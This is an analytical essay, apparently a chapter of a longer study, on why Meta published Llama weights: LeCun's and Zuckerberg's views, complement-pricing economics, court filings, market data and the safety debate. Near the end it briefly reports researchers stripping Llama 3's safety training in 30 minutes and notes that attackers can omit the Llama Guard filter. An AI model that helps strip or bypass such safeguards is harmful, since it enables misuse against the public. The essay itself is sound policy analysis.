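LeCun worries far more about who will own AI. He told Thompson that the "biggest danger" was a future in which AI assistants mediate every interaction people have with the digital world. He argued that every assistant has some bias, so people need many to choose from, with different languages and values, just as they need a diverse press. In his view, no company in California will build good assistants for every culture, but local developers could if they had a strong open model to start from. In June 2026, *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (Kitson, 2026) reported that he had attacked American restrictions that kept foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. He said "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no" and compared the restrictions with attempts to suppress the printing press.

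In remarks that Fortune (2026) reported in August, Amodei agreed that AI tends to concentrate economic power, because powerful models take so much computing power to train and run. But he said that open models only partly solve the problem, since they need that computing power too. Muse Spark Open supports his point, since its weights alone fill most of a terabyte of memory. Still, running a finished model costs far less than training one, so a university or a medium-sized company can afford to run a model it could never afford to train.

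LeCun's forecast also leaves much power with a few organisations. He told Thompson that he expected two or three dominant models, one or two of them open. Whoever trains a dominant open model decides what goes into the next version and whether to publish it, as Meta's users learned in April 2026. LeCun seems to recognise this problem, because he now promotes Project Tapestry, in which many countries would train a shared model while keeping control of their data.

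Hinton has a more fundamental objection to publishing the weights of large models, which he has likened to selling nuclear weapons in an electronics shop. Spreading power widely is a good remedy for its abuse when no single holder can do irreparable damage, but Hinton thinks AI will eventually make such damage possible. LeCun's usual answer is that good people with better AI will stop bad people with worse AI, much as police forces stop criminals. At VivaTech he said that email had brought spam and scams and that people had fixed those too. His argument is persuasive for fraud and perhaps for hacking, where a defender can install a patch within hours, but much less so for Amodei's example of a virus.

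### Which of these are reasons to publish weights

LeCun's argument about language models supports publishing only present models. In the rule from the first section, it lowers p, the chance of disaster, only while models lack the abilities he says they lack. Someone who accepted only this argument of his should become more reluctant with each release. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook with Zuckerberg and now funds AI safety work, took roughly this position when he told Goldman that he wasn't against open models but objected to releasing "ever more powerful versions".

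The claim that machines have no wish to dominate is relevant to accidents but not to misuse, because a terrorist who downloads a model already intends harm.

Taken alone, LeCun's confidence in guardrails is a reason to keep weights private. In his design, the guardrail cost is a part of the program that training cannot change, but anyone who has the program can edit the code to remove it. To support both built-in guardrails and open weights, LeCun also has to rely on his claim that well-behaved systems will defeat the altered ones.

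Only the fear of concentrated control (B in the first section) gives a positive reason to publish, and it still applies if the danger is real. The worried leader in that section, who put p at 10 per cent, faced a total cost of 130 against a gain of 100. If B is above 30, publishing becomes the better choice with no change in p. But at a p of 50 per cent, the total cost would be 530, and B would have to be above 430. LeCun never has to say how high p could be before he would oppose publishing, because he puts the risk of extinction at practically nothing.

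### The quarrel with Amodei

LeCun has become harsher since leaving Meta at the end of 2025. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (May 2026), he called talk of extinction "extremely destructive" and said it was making some high school students depressed. By October, according to Forlini, he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with AI agents and was not worried "at all" about extinction. He blamed effective altruism, a philosophical movement long interested in AI risk, for "paranoia" inside AI labs, and called Amodei "deluded". Amodei has denied being an effective altruist, though he and several of Anthropic's founding staff have attended the movement's events.

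On 22 November LeCun went further and accused Amodei of bad faith. *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud* (Faisal, 2026) quotes his claim that Amodei had been "hyping the dangers so that open models would be made illegal" ever since GPT-2. LeCun was responding to a video in which Amodei told a Senate committee in July 2023 that a developer loses all control over a model once it has published the weights. The accusation of bad faith is hard to reconcile with the accusation that Amodei is deluded, which implies that he believes his own warnings. LeCun also called effective altruists "a messianic cult that wants to save humanity from itself". He may therefore see the two accusations as compatible, because people who sincerely think that only they can be trusted with AI would also want to control it.

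LeCun's mention of GPT-2 partly supports his argument. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), a Chinese report on the quarrel, recounts the episode. In February 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then a senior research executive, withheld the full model of 1.5 billion parameters because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. When Cornell researchers later tested the credibility of its texts on a ten-point scale, the full model scored 6.91, and a version half the size, which OpenAI had released in August, scored 6.72. Withholding the larger one had therefore done very little to protect the public. But OpenAI published it that November, which would be odd if the aim was to outlaw open models, and a false alarm about a weak model in 2019 is little evidence about the risks of much stronger ones in 2026.

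LeCun said at VivaTech in June that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal". Amodei replied in Anthropic's July statement that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He asked instead for tighter controls on selling advanced chips to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

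LeCun's accusation is therefore wrong about what Anthropic has asked for, and neither Faisal nor French Tech Journal gives an example of Anthropic lobbying for a ban. A more defensible version is that safety tests could block open releases while allowing closed products. If a test found that a model could help make a biological weapon once somebody had removed its safeguards, its maker could still sell filtered access to it but could not safely publish the weights. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that closed laboratories stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open models, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, call this regulatory capture. Amodei answers that tests should settle whether open models are more dangerous, and that some new training methods may make them safer.

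LeCun is inferring a motive from an interest, as people do when they say that Meta published Llama only for money. Amodei does profit from selling closed models. LeCun now chairs AMI Labs, a company that raised about a billion dollars on the bet that language models are a dead end, so he has an interest too. But he said much the same about extinction before AMI Labs existed and has kept saying it since Meta stopped paying him, which suggests that he believes it.

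### His authority over Llama

LeCun's sincerity helps explain Meta's decisions only to the extent that he could influence them, and he had little formal power. He stopped directing FAIR in 2018, four years before Meta released OPT, and stayed on as chief AI scientist, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune (2025). Goldman reports that in January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR into the part of the company that made its apps, and LeCun began reporting to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. In July 2025 LeCun told Thompson, "I have nobody reporting to me."

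LeCun did not build Llama either. The Decoder's *Meta AI's Yann LeCun says he played only an indirect role* quotes a post on X, which Blockchain News dates to 27 November 2025. In the post, he denied working on any version, apart from a "very indirect" role in the first and pushing for the second to be released openly. He had reason to distance himself from Llama, since Llama 4 had disappointed people and he was about to leave Meta. Still, his account is consistent with what others have said about who did the work.

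LeCun had influence with Zuckerberg. The New York Times (2023) describes a conversation between them in a lunch queue at Meta's headquarters about six weeks after ChatGPT appeared. LeCun warned that Meta should match OpenAI's technology and build an assistant that could act for people on the internet, or websites like Facebook might become extinct. He had also long argued that openness would help Meta catch up. At dinner that evening Zuckerberg told him, "I think you're right." The newspaper's account came from a person familiar with the conversation, and very few people could have known about it.

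LeCun made a business case in that conversation, and Zuckerberg accepted it. They discussed the possible extinction of Facebook, but not of humanity. Those who opposed the release were also concerned about the risk to Meta. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned about regulators, and the legal and policy teams reminded Zuckerberg of the years of trouble over hate speech and misinformation. Zuckerberg then released the first LLaMA to about 4,000 researchers, which gave LeCun part of what he wanted. LeCun got the rest with Llama 2, after the weekly debates of that summer.

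LeCun was an effective advocate for release in 2023, according to several people besides himself. No colleague has described him winning a release by persuading Zuckerberg that catastrophe was impossible. His scepticism may have helped indirectly. If Meta's most eminent scientist had shared Hinton's fears, the lawyers would have had a powerful ally, and Zuckerberg would have had to overrule both. For the releases from Llama 3 onwards, there is no evidence that LeCun advocated on the scale he did in 2023, and he claims no role in them.

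### Steady views and a changing policy

In 2024 LeCun praised Zuckerberg's commitment to openness and wrote that AI platforms "must be open", like the software underneath the internet. Quartz contrasts this with Zuckerberg's 2025 memo on superintelligence, which did not mention open source. By December 2025, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) had reported that Meta's next big model might be closed so that the company could sell access to it. Meta released a closed model in April 2026, although LeCun's relevant views had not changed.

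This shows that LeCun's doubts about catastrophe were not enough to keep Meta's models open. But he had less influence in 2025 than in 2023, which makes it much weaker evidence for the commercial explanation than it would otherwise be. Former employees had told Goldman that FAIR was "dying a slow death" while Meta favoured commercial teams, Fortune (2025) noted that November, a month after Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that LeCun clashed with the company over new rules for publishing research. In September 2025 he considered stepping down, partly because Meta had named Shengjia Zhao chief scientist of its new superintelligence laboratories.

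This loss of standing could change a decision even if the advisers' beliefs and Meta's business prospects stayed the same. In the first section's example of a calm leader, Meta publishes as long as p is below 7 per cent. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that LeCun puts p at zero, Zuckerberg's other advisers put it at 10 per cent, and Zuckerberg takes a weighted average. If he gives LeCun half the weight, he gets 5 per cent and publishes, but if he gives LeCun only a tenth, he gets 9 per cent and keeps the model closed. An outsider who knew only that LeCun's opinion had stayed the same would wrongly conclude that beliefs had played no part.

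LeCun's consistency is also not evidence of what Zuckerberg, who made the decisions, believed. Zuckerberg said in 2023 that he might reconsider openness if AI reached superintelligence, a reservation LeCun did not share. The two could therefore have agreed about Llama 2 and disagreed about its successors without either changing his views.

Meta began publishing weights again in August 2026, months after LeCun had left, so he was evidently not necessary for openness, at least by then. Yet in an essay that month, Zuckerberg described a few laboratories keeping powerful AI for themselves as the most dangerous outcome, which is very close to what LeCun had been saying for years. Zuckerberg may have learned this view from LeCun or reached it through his own long resentment of Apple's control over the iPhone, and no published account shows which.

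## The July 2024 letter: how free models can pay a company that does not sell them

Zuckerberg published his letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, in July 2024, on the day Meta released Llama 3.1. He argued that open models were good for developers, for Meta and for the world, partly because he thought them safer. He brought up Apple early in the few paragraphs about Meta's own interests, where he said openly that the company expected to gain and gave reasons that outsiders can partly check.

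Investors had been asking for those reasons since April 2023. Zuckerberg answered them at length on the call of 1 February 2024 (Meta, *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call*, 2024). He described the Llama models as general infrastructure, which Meta shares while keeping its products private, and listed what the company got from sharing them. The July letter gives a similar list with Apple added.

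### What Zuckerberg claimed

Meta reaches most of its users through phones whose software Apple and Google control. Zuckerberg complained in the letter that Apple taxes developers, applies arbitrary rules and blocks products that Meta would like to ship. He called this experience a "major reason" for his support of open AI, according to Shibu's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple’s ‘Constrained’ Platform Is the ‘Major Reason’ He’s Pushing* (2024). In 2021 Apple began requiring apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta told investors in February 2022 that this would cost it about $10 billion in sales that year. In April 2023 its chief financial officer, Susan Li, was still explaining how Meta was repairing its advertising system, according to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023). If Meta rented a model from OpenAI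 or Google, the owner could likewise raise the price, change the terms or keep the best version for its own products.

That is a good reason for Meta to own a model, but Google also owns one and keeps its strongest versions closed. Zuckerberg based his further argument for publishing Llama on the history of Unix, an operating system that several companies sold in closed versions until the free Linux displaced most of them. If only Meta used Llama, he wrote, nobody else would build tools for it, make it cheaper to run or adapt chips to it. A week later he told investors, in remarks that Computer Weekly reported, that models "are ecosystems" and that Meta needed developers across the industry to use Llama.

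Meta might benefit through chip design, for example. Chip designers have to decide years ahead which calculations to speed up, and will favour those that popular models need. If many of a designer's customers run Llama, Meta can buy chips that suit Llama without paying for the design work. This depends on Llama being popular, which releasing it for free does not guarantee.

Zuckerberg also expected AI to remain so competitive that publishing any one model would not give away a large lead. In February he had told investors that other open models would be available anyway, while Meta's own data and the way it built models into its apps would stay private. The argument would fail for a company with a clear lead, but it was reasonable for Meta in July 2024. Llama 3.1 roughly matched the best closed models, which had been on sale for months, so a competitor who studied it would have learned little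 about how to get ahead.

His simplest point was that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so releasing weights for free did not undercut its revenue. Meta's accounts support this. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024), Li reported revenue of $39.1 billion for the quarter, of which $38.3 billion, or 98 per cent, came from advertising in Meta's apps. Most of the rest came from headsets, smart glasses and paid messaging on WhatsApp.

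This part of the letter omits recruitment, one of the benefits on the February list. Zuckerberg had told investors that open work helped Meta recruit the best people and called this "a very big deal". He may have thought it less suitable for a letter to developers, some of whom worked for the companies Meta was recruiting from.

### Open Compute and PyTorch

Zuckerberg's last argument was that openness had worked for the company before. In 2011, Facebook began publishing the designs of its servers and data centres through the Open Compute Project. Manufacturers could then make the same equipment for many customers, and larger production runs lowered the price Facebook paid. He said in January 2014 that the company had saved more than a billion dollars in three years, and by 2024 he put the savings at "billions".

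Those totals mix two kinds of saving. Facebook's engineers had designed cheaper servers by leaving out parts the company did not need, which would have saved money even if the designs had stayed secret. Publishing the designs also lowered prices, because other customers ordered the same equipment, but the totals do not show how much of the saving came from this.

Llama also differs from a server. Meta buys servers, so it gains directly when they get cheaper, but it makes Llama itself. The things around the model, such as the chips and the software that runs it, can still get cheaper for Meta. PyTorch, the free software for building and training neural networks that FAIR released in 2017, is a closer comparison, and engineers at many other companies have since corrected and extended it. But an outside engineer can rewrite one line of PyTorch and send it back for Meta's engineers to read and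 accept, which isn't possible with a weight because no single weight has a readable meaning. Outsiders mostly help Llama by inventing methods that Meta can copy.

*Igniting Innovation* (2024), by the economists Daniel Yue and Frank Nagle, compares contributions to PyTorch before and after Meta handed control of the software to a new foundation in September 2022. Meta's contributions fell, while those of outside companies rose. The rise came from companies that make products to go with PyTorch, such as chip makers, not from those that simply use it. A chip maker has reason to be wary of investing in technology that one company controls, since that company can later change direction or the terms.

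Meta alone decided what went into each version of Llama, which licence it carried and whether there would be another. So the precedent supports Zuckerberg less than he suggested, and outside companies that built around Llama took a risk that became obvious when Meta made its flagship model closed in April 2026.

### Commoditizing a complement

The usual name for Meta's strategy comes from an essay that Zuckerberg did not cite, Joel Spolsky's *Strategy Letter V* (2002). Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft, asked why large companies were paying programmers to write software that anyone could have free. He concluded that most of them were doing it "because it’s a good business strategy for them". *Laws of Tech*, a later essay on the writer Gwern's website, suggests that Spolsky probably got the idea from *Information Rules* (1999), a book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

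A substitute is something people buy instead of a product, as they might buy chicken when beef is expensive. A complement is something they buy along with it. If flights to Miami get cheaper, more people go there and hotels can fill more rooms at higher prices. Hotel owners therefore want flights to be as cheap as possible. Flights reach their lowest sustainable price when many airlines offer much the same flight, because none can charge more than the others. Spolsky called this the commodity price and advised companies to push the price of their complements down to it. He thought IBM was doing this when it funded free software, since by then it made much of its money from consultants who installed and adapted software for customers.

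Spolsky also used Sun Microsystems, which sold computers, as a warning. Sun was helping to make software free, which should have raised demand for its machines. But it was also promoting Java, a programming language whose programs run on any manufacturer's computer, which made Sun's machines interchangeable with its competitors'. Spolsky could not see where Sun expected to make its profit. A company following his advice has to know which of its products it means to charge for.

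### A worked example

Suppose people need two things together, an AI model (A) and a service that uses it (B). A rival sells the model at a price pA, and Meta sells the service at a price pB. The number of people who buy the pair is

Q = 12 − pA − pB

Neither product costs anything to supply, and each company sets the price that earns it the most. The rival earns pA × (12 − pA − pB), which is highest when pA is half of 12 − pB. Meta's best pB is likewise half of 12 − pA. Both conditions hold only when each price is 4. The pair then costs 8, four people buy it, and each company earns 16.

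If somebody releases an equally good model for free, Meta can charge 6 for its service. Six people buy, and Meta earns 36. That is 20 more than before, so Meta would be willing to spend up to 20 to make the model free. Meta would also gain from a smaller fall in the model's price.

| Price of the model | Meta's best price for its service | Buyers | Meta's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
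| 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 | 10 |
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 36 | 0 |

Buyers also gain, because the pair now costs them 6 instead of 8. The French economist Antoine Augustin Cournot explained why in 1838. When separate companies sell goods that people use together, each adds its own markup and ignores the sales the other loses as a result. Of Meta's extra 20 in profit, 16 equals the profit the rival lost, and the other 4 comes from removing the second markup.

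Suppose there are also customers who want the model but have no use for Meta's service, such as a bank that needs to sort its documents. Their demand is 12 − p, and Meta is the only company that can sell them a model. It would charge 6 and earn 36. Publishing the weights now brings Meta 20 but costs it that 36, so Meta should keep the model closed. In the rule from the first section, the 20 is part of G, the gain from openness, and the 36 is S, the lost sales. If this group were half the size, Meta could earn only 18 from it and would do better to publish.

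In July 2024, Meta would have had to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which already sold strong models. When several companies offer similar models, they undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of supplying one, which is zero in the example. Meta could then earn almost nothing from the bank, however much the bank needed a model.

But competition also makes publishing less useful. If rivals had already pushed the price of the model down to 1, Meta would charge 5.5 for its service and earn 30.25, and a free model would add only 5.75. Zuckerberg argued that Meta lost little by publishing Llama because AI was competitive, but that competition also gave Meta less need to publish it, since rivals were already making models cheap.

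### Where Meta's business differs from the example

The biggest difference is that Meta builds its own model. It can put that model into its service, keep the weights private, charge 6 for the pair and earn the full 36. If it could also sell the model to the bank, it would earn 72 in all. Meta already gets the free model it needs by training one, so making the model free to everybody helps it further only if people outside the company choose and pay for models to use alongside Meta's services.

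A shop may pay one company for a model that answers its customers and pay Meta to carry the conversation on WhatsApp, so a cheaper model gives the shop more reason to use WhatsApp. Someone who makes videos with cheap AI tools may post more of them on Instagram. On the July 2024 call, Li said Meta expected generative AI to bring in money through customised advertisements, business messaging, an assistant and AI-generated content. She also reported that more than a million advertisers had used Meta's own generative tools in the previous month, but Meta could have offered those tools with a private model.

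Meta's users also pay nothing, so Meta has no price of 6 to raise. It gains only if cheaper AI leads people to spend more time in its apps or advertisers to spend more on reaching them. Free weights do not make a model free to use, since somebody has to pay for the computers. In the letter, Zuckerberg said that running the largest Llama 3.1 cost about half as much as running GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

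An AI assistant might also draw people away from Meta, as LeCun had warned Zuckerberg. Suppose demand for Meta's service is 12 − pB + pA/2, so that people spend more time on Instagram when assistants cost more. Meta then charges 7 and earns 49 if the model is priced at 4, but earns only 36 if the model is free. In that case Meta should want AI to be expensive, and giving Llama away would be a mistake. Assistants are probably complements to some of Meta's business and substitutes for the rest, and neither the letter nor the earnings calls contain an estimate of the balance between the two.

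### Whether Meta meant to damage its rivals

Zuckerberg wrote that releasing weights would undercut the revenue of companies that sell models, but not Meta's. That was the closest he came to saying that Meta published Llama to hurt OpenAI or Google. The doubters in The Star's report went further, saying that Meta wanted to blow the field open.

Meta's behaviour may not reveal which of them is right. In the worked example, Meta wants only to earn more from its own service, yet most of its gain matches the rival's loss. An executive who disliked OpenAI and one who never thought about it would therefore both publish the model. They would act differently only if hurting the rival cost Meta more than it brought in. A hostile company might, for example, pay cloud companies to run Llama at a loss until nobody could make money from a closed model. What is known of Meta's arrangements with cloud companies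 suggests it was not doing this, because they were paying Meta.

### The revenue-sharing deals

Those arrangements came to light in *Kadrey v. Meta*, the writers' copyright case. A filing unredacted on 19 March 2025 showed that companies hosting Llama gave Meta part of what they earned from its users, but it did not name them, according to The Daily Star's *Meta’s Llama AI generates revenue through cloud hosting deals, lawsuit reveals*. Meta's public list of hosts included Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, Databricks, Groq, Dell and Snowflake, though some of them may have paid nothing. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria later allowed Meta to keep its partners' names secret, but not its spending on generative AI or its revenue estimates.

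Companies could download Llama and run it on their own machines without paying Meta, but those that lacked the machines could pay a cloud company per query, and Meta might receive a share. Meta could recover a little of the revenue it gave up by releasing the weights for free, but it could not have asked for much. The 700-million-user clause gave it bargaining power over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but smaller hosts needed no special permission, and customers would have moved to them if a large fee had made the big clouds expensive.

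Zuckerberg had told investors in July 2023 that he wanted such deals, so they were hardly scandalous. But they complicate his statement that Meta was not in the business of selling access, since Meta may have been collecting a share of other companies' sales when he wrote it. Meta moved closer to selling access itself in April 2025, when it previewed its own interface for Llama (Huang, 2025, *Meta Plays Catch-Up, But Is It Working?*).

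The court papers also show that in June 2024, a month before the letter, Meta forecast generative AI revenue of $2 billion to $3 billion in 2025 and $460 billion to $1.4 trillion over ten years, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025). *Meta forecasted it would make $1.4T in revenue from generative AI* (2025) points out that the documents do not specify which products Meta was counting. Revenue from better advertisements may therefore make up much of the total.

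The 2025 figure is at most 1.5 per cent of Meta's $201 billion revenue that year. The ten-year figures average $46 billion to $140 billion a year, and the upper average is about 70 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. So Zuckerberg was telling the truth when he wrote that Meta had few model sales to protect, but the company already expected to make a great deal of money from the technology in some form. A firm that expects this should review its policy on free weights as that revenue approaches.

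In June 2025, Chhabria quoted the forecasts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) and found that Llama "was ultimately developed for commercial reasons". He was deciding whether Meta's copying of books was fair use, and a commercial purpose counts against that defense. He did not have to consider why Meta published the weights, and a company that builds a model for profit can publish it for another reason.

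According to the *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply* (2025), Meta told the court only that "it hopes one day to recoup its significant investment", while the writers' lawyers called Llama part of a calculated bet on enormous profits. The lawyers on both sides had motives for these descriptions. It suited Meta to make its commercial plans sound vague in court, whereas Zuckerberg had an incentive to make them sound definite on earnings calls.

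### Effects on rivals' prices

If Llama made models cheaper, rivals' prices should have fallen. OpenAI charges by the token, a piece of text a little shorter than the average word. The table gives the launch prices of the main general-purpose models OpenAI released while Llama was catching up.

| Date | OpenAI model | Dollars per million tokens read | Dollars per million tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
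| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 30 | 60 |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 30 |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | 15 |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o, new version | 2.50 | 10 |

The last cut came two weeks after Llama 3.1, and Google sharply cut the price of a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, in the same month. The timing fits TIME's report that Llama was putting pressure on competitors. But OpenAI had already lowered its price for reading text by five sixths before Meta published anything as good as GPT-4, and it had released a very cheap small model, GPT-4o mini, five days before Llama 3.1. Faster chips, better software and competition from Google and Anthropic can explain most of the drop in prices. Llama probably sped up a drop that was happening anyway, but we can't tell from the price lists by how much.

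### How widely people used Llama

Meta counted almost 350 million downloads of Llama by the end of August 2024 and more than a billion by March 2025. These figures overstate the number of users, because a company's computers may download the same model automatically many times. The tools and products that outsiders built are better evidence of the ecosystem Zuckerberg wanted. In March 2023, soon after the first LLaMA leaked, the programmer Georgi Gerganov wrote llama.cpp, free software that runs such models on an ordinary laptop. Chip companies such as Groq and Cerebras later used Llama to advertise the speed of their machines.

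Paying customers mostly chose other companies' models. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in its *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* that Llama had 9 per cent of companies' use of language models, against 32 per cent for Anthropic and 25 per cent for OpenAI. It also found that the share of work companies gave to open models of any kind had fallen from 19 to 13 per cent in six months. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in these results.

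Nagle and Yue reached a similar conclusion from different data in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025). They examined traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many competing models. Closed models handled about 80 per cent of the text, although they cost about six times as much on average as open models, which usually matched their performance within months. Nagle and Yue estimated that customers could have saved around $25 billion in 2025 by switching whenever an open model was cheaper and at least as good.

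This fits poorly with the complement explanation. Free models had become good enough to replace many closed ones, but most buyers still paid for closed models. They may have valued reliability, support or a familiar supplier, or they may not have looked for alternatives. Whatever the reason, publishing weights did not bring the price buyers paid close to the commodity price. On the July 2024 call, Zuckerberg had predicted that Llama 3.1 would mark the point when open models began to become the industry standard, as Linux had, but a year later companies were moving toward closed models.

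### Savings and costs

Zuckerberg told investors in the spring of 2024 that cost efficiency was one of the main areas where he expected open source to help (Meta, 2024). He gave no figure for Llama then or in the letter. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that April, he reasoned that Meta would spend tens of billions of dollars or more on AI, so if outsiders found ways to run models 10 per cent more cheaply, Meta would save billions.

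The 10 per cent was hypothetical, but a much smaller improvement would be worth having. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta expected capital spending of $37 billion to $40 billion in 2024, most of it for AI infrastructure. One per cent of that is about $400 million. Much of the equipment ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements, and improvements in Llama may not apply to those systems, so each percentage point would have saved less.

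Critics have doubted that such benefits justify the expense. Stratechery, the analyst Ben Thompson's newsletter, said in 2023 that Meta could sense an opportunity in open source but "isn’t yet quite sure how to take advantage of it". On the April 2023 call, Ross Sandler of Barclays asked whether open models would mainly bring people to Meta's apps or would become a business of their own through paid interfaces.

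If Meta would have built Llama for its own apps anyway, the benefits of openness only have to outweigh the cost of preparing the release, the lost sales and the help to competitors. Some of this criticism instead compares those benefits with the whole cost of building the model. Savings of a few hundred million dollars could easily have outweighed the downsides of publishing in 2024, but they could not have paid for training a series of models that Meta did not otherwise need.

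A better objection, which starts from what Zuckerberg told investors in February 2024, is that if other open models were going to exist anyway, Meta could have let other companies publish theirs and used the tools and methods outsiders developed for them. Many of those tools work with any model of a similar design. Zuckerberg answered that new inventions are easier to build into Meta's products when the industry works with Meta's own technology. This is plausible, but it is a smaller advantage than having open models at all.

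Patel also asked whether Meta would still give away a model that had cost $10 billion to train. Zuckerberg said it would, as long as doing so helped Meta. He pointed out that the company had never published the code for Instagram. He also said the decision would be harder if the model itself became the product, because Meta would then be commoditizing its own business.

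## When Meta says it would withhold a model

Zuckerberg's early public remarks on AI risk were dismissive. During a live broadcast in July 2017, a viewer asked him about Elon Musk, who had just told American governors that AI threatened the existence of civilisation. Zuckerberg said he did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", and called their warnings "pretty irresponsible". He added that anyone arguing against AI was arguing against safer cars and better medical diagnoses. Musk replied that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was "limited".

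Facebook had no large language model to release in 2017, so Zuckerberg was not defending a release, and his remarks are fairly good evidence of what he thought. But he was talking about much weaker systems, and he had qualified his view by April 2024, when he told Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that Meta had not committed to publishing everything it built. He said the company would withhold a model if it showed some "qualitative change" in what it could do and Meta felt that publishing it would be irresponsible.

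Patel asked what such a change might be. Zuckerberg said it was hard to name one in advance, because any product can behave badly and what matters is whether its maker can mitigate the behaviour. He compared AI with social media, where Meta had gradually identified 18 or 19 categories of harm. He also said that AI concentrated in a few hands could be as dangerous as AI that everyone had.

LeCun gave no condition for withholding a model. Zuckerberg did, but nobody outside Meta could have told when a model met it. His condition also depended on mitigation, which a user with the weights can undo.

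### The safety argument in the July 2024 letter

Zuckerberg gave a fuller argument three months later in his letter on Llama 3.1, where he divided harm into unintentional and intentional. Unintentional harm is harm that nobody running the system wants. His examples ranged from bad health advice to a model that copies itself or pursues a goal at humanity's expense. He thought this category covered most of people's worries, including most catastrophic scenarios, and that open models were safer in this respect because anyone could examine them, as with open source software.

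The comparison with software is only partly right, because nobody can spot a flaw by reading a model's weights the way a programmer can spot a mistake by reading code. Outsiders can still experiment on an open model in ways that a paid interface does not allow, and some useful safety research has depended on this. Fixing a flaw is harder, because Meta cannot replace the copies that people have already downloaded.

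Zuckerberg treated intentional harm, or misuse, as the harder case for openness. He argued that models learn from information already on the internet, so the right starting point is whether a model helps an attacker more than a search engine would. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes how Meta had tried to measure this. Meta asked teams of two to spend six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some with only the internet and others with a Llama 3 model as well. Experts in the field assessed the plans, and the researchers found no significant improvement among the teams with Llama.

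This was a sensible experiment, and its result supported publishing Llama 3.1. But it tested only planning, and an attacker also has to make the weapon work in a laboratory. A study can also find no significant difference because it was too small to detect one.

The choice of comparison matters more as models improve. Suppose a small group with a search engine has a 1 per cent chance of carrying out an attack, and each new generation of models raises that chance by a fifth. A company publishes any model that raises it by less than half. If the company compares each model with the one before, every model passes, and after five generations the chance is about 2.5 per cent. If it compares each model with the search engine, the third fails, because the chance has by then risen by about 73 per cent (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73). Zuckerberg made the comparison with a search engine in his letter, but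 Meta's later written rules do not always do so.

He accepted that individuals might one day use AI to "fabricate entirely new harms", but argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and big institutions would have more computing power and could stop attackers who had less. He wrote that Meta already protected its social networks this way, using large AI systems to catch people who used smaller ones.

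### Attacks that computing power does not stop

When an attack happens on a social network, the defender owns the network. Meta can examine every post and delete an account within seconds, whereas defenders elsewhere often have to persuade other people to act.

An attacker might need 10 days to find and exploit a flaw in software that hospitals use. A defender with a hundred times the computing power could find it in a tenth of a day, but if the hospitals take 30 days to install the repair, they are exposed to attack for about 20 days. Giving the defender a thousand times the computing power would shorten this by only a couple of hours. Zuckerberg's argument still has some force, because defenders can start looking first and repairs can spread quickly. In his August 2026 essay, he pointed out that Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to repair vulnerabilities during a security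 incident.

Biological attack is the strongest counterexample. Moderna designed its covid vaccine within two days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until that December. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time between, so even instant design would have saved at most two days. An attacker doesn't have to run a trial or protect a whole population. If AI gives both sides the same scientific help, the attacker may gain more from it.

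In the 2026 essay, Zuckerberg wrote that governments should control the production and distribution of dangerous materials, which he expected to be easier than controlling knowledge, and approve new treatments faster. He noted that people had been able to synthesise harmful compounds for decades and had rarely done much damage with them. But he called for "additional humility" about biological and chemical risk because there were few precedents to show how likely harm was. He wrote that the strategy should change if harmful cases began to appear.

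This is far from the contempt of 2017, because a leader who admits he cannot estimate a probability is not claiming it is zero. But waiting for harmful cases works much better for a closed model than for an open one, because Meta cannot recall an open model after the first attack.

A publisher also cannot rely on a model to refuse harmful requests. Dmitrii Volkov of Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported in July 2024 that he had removed the safety training from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in 30 minutes on a single graphics chip. An attacker can also leave out Llama Guard, the separate filter that Meta released alongside its models.

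### Whether secrecy would keep models from China

The letter's last safety argument was that keeping American models closed, as some people wanted, would not keep them from China, because China was good at espionage and "stealing models that fit on a thumb drive is relatively easy". Zuckerberg thought a closed policy would leave the best models with a few large companies and America's adversaries, while universities and start-ups went without.

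He was right about the size. At two bytes per weight, the largest Llama 3.1 model takes up 810 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. But a thief has to break in, may be caught, and has to break in again for the next model. Publishing gives the model to every government and criminal group at once, at no risk to them. Laboratories that are easy to rob could also improve their security, as Meta later promised to do for its most dangerous models.

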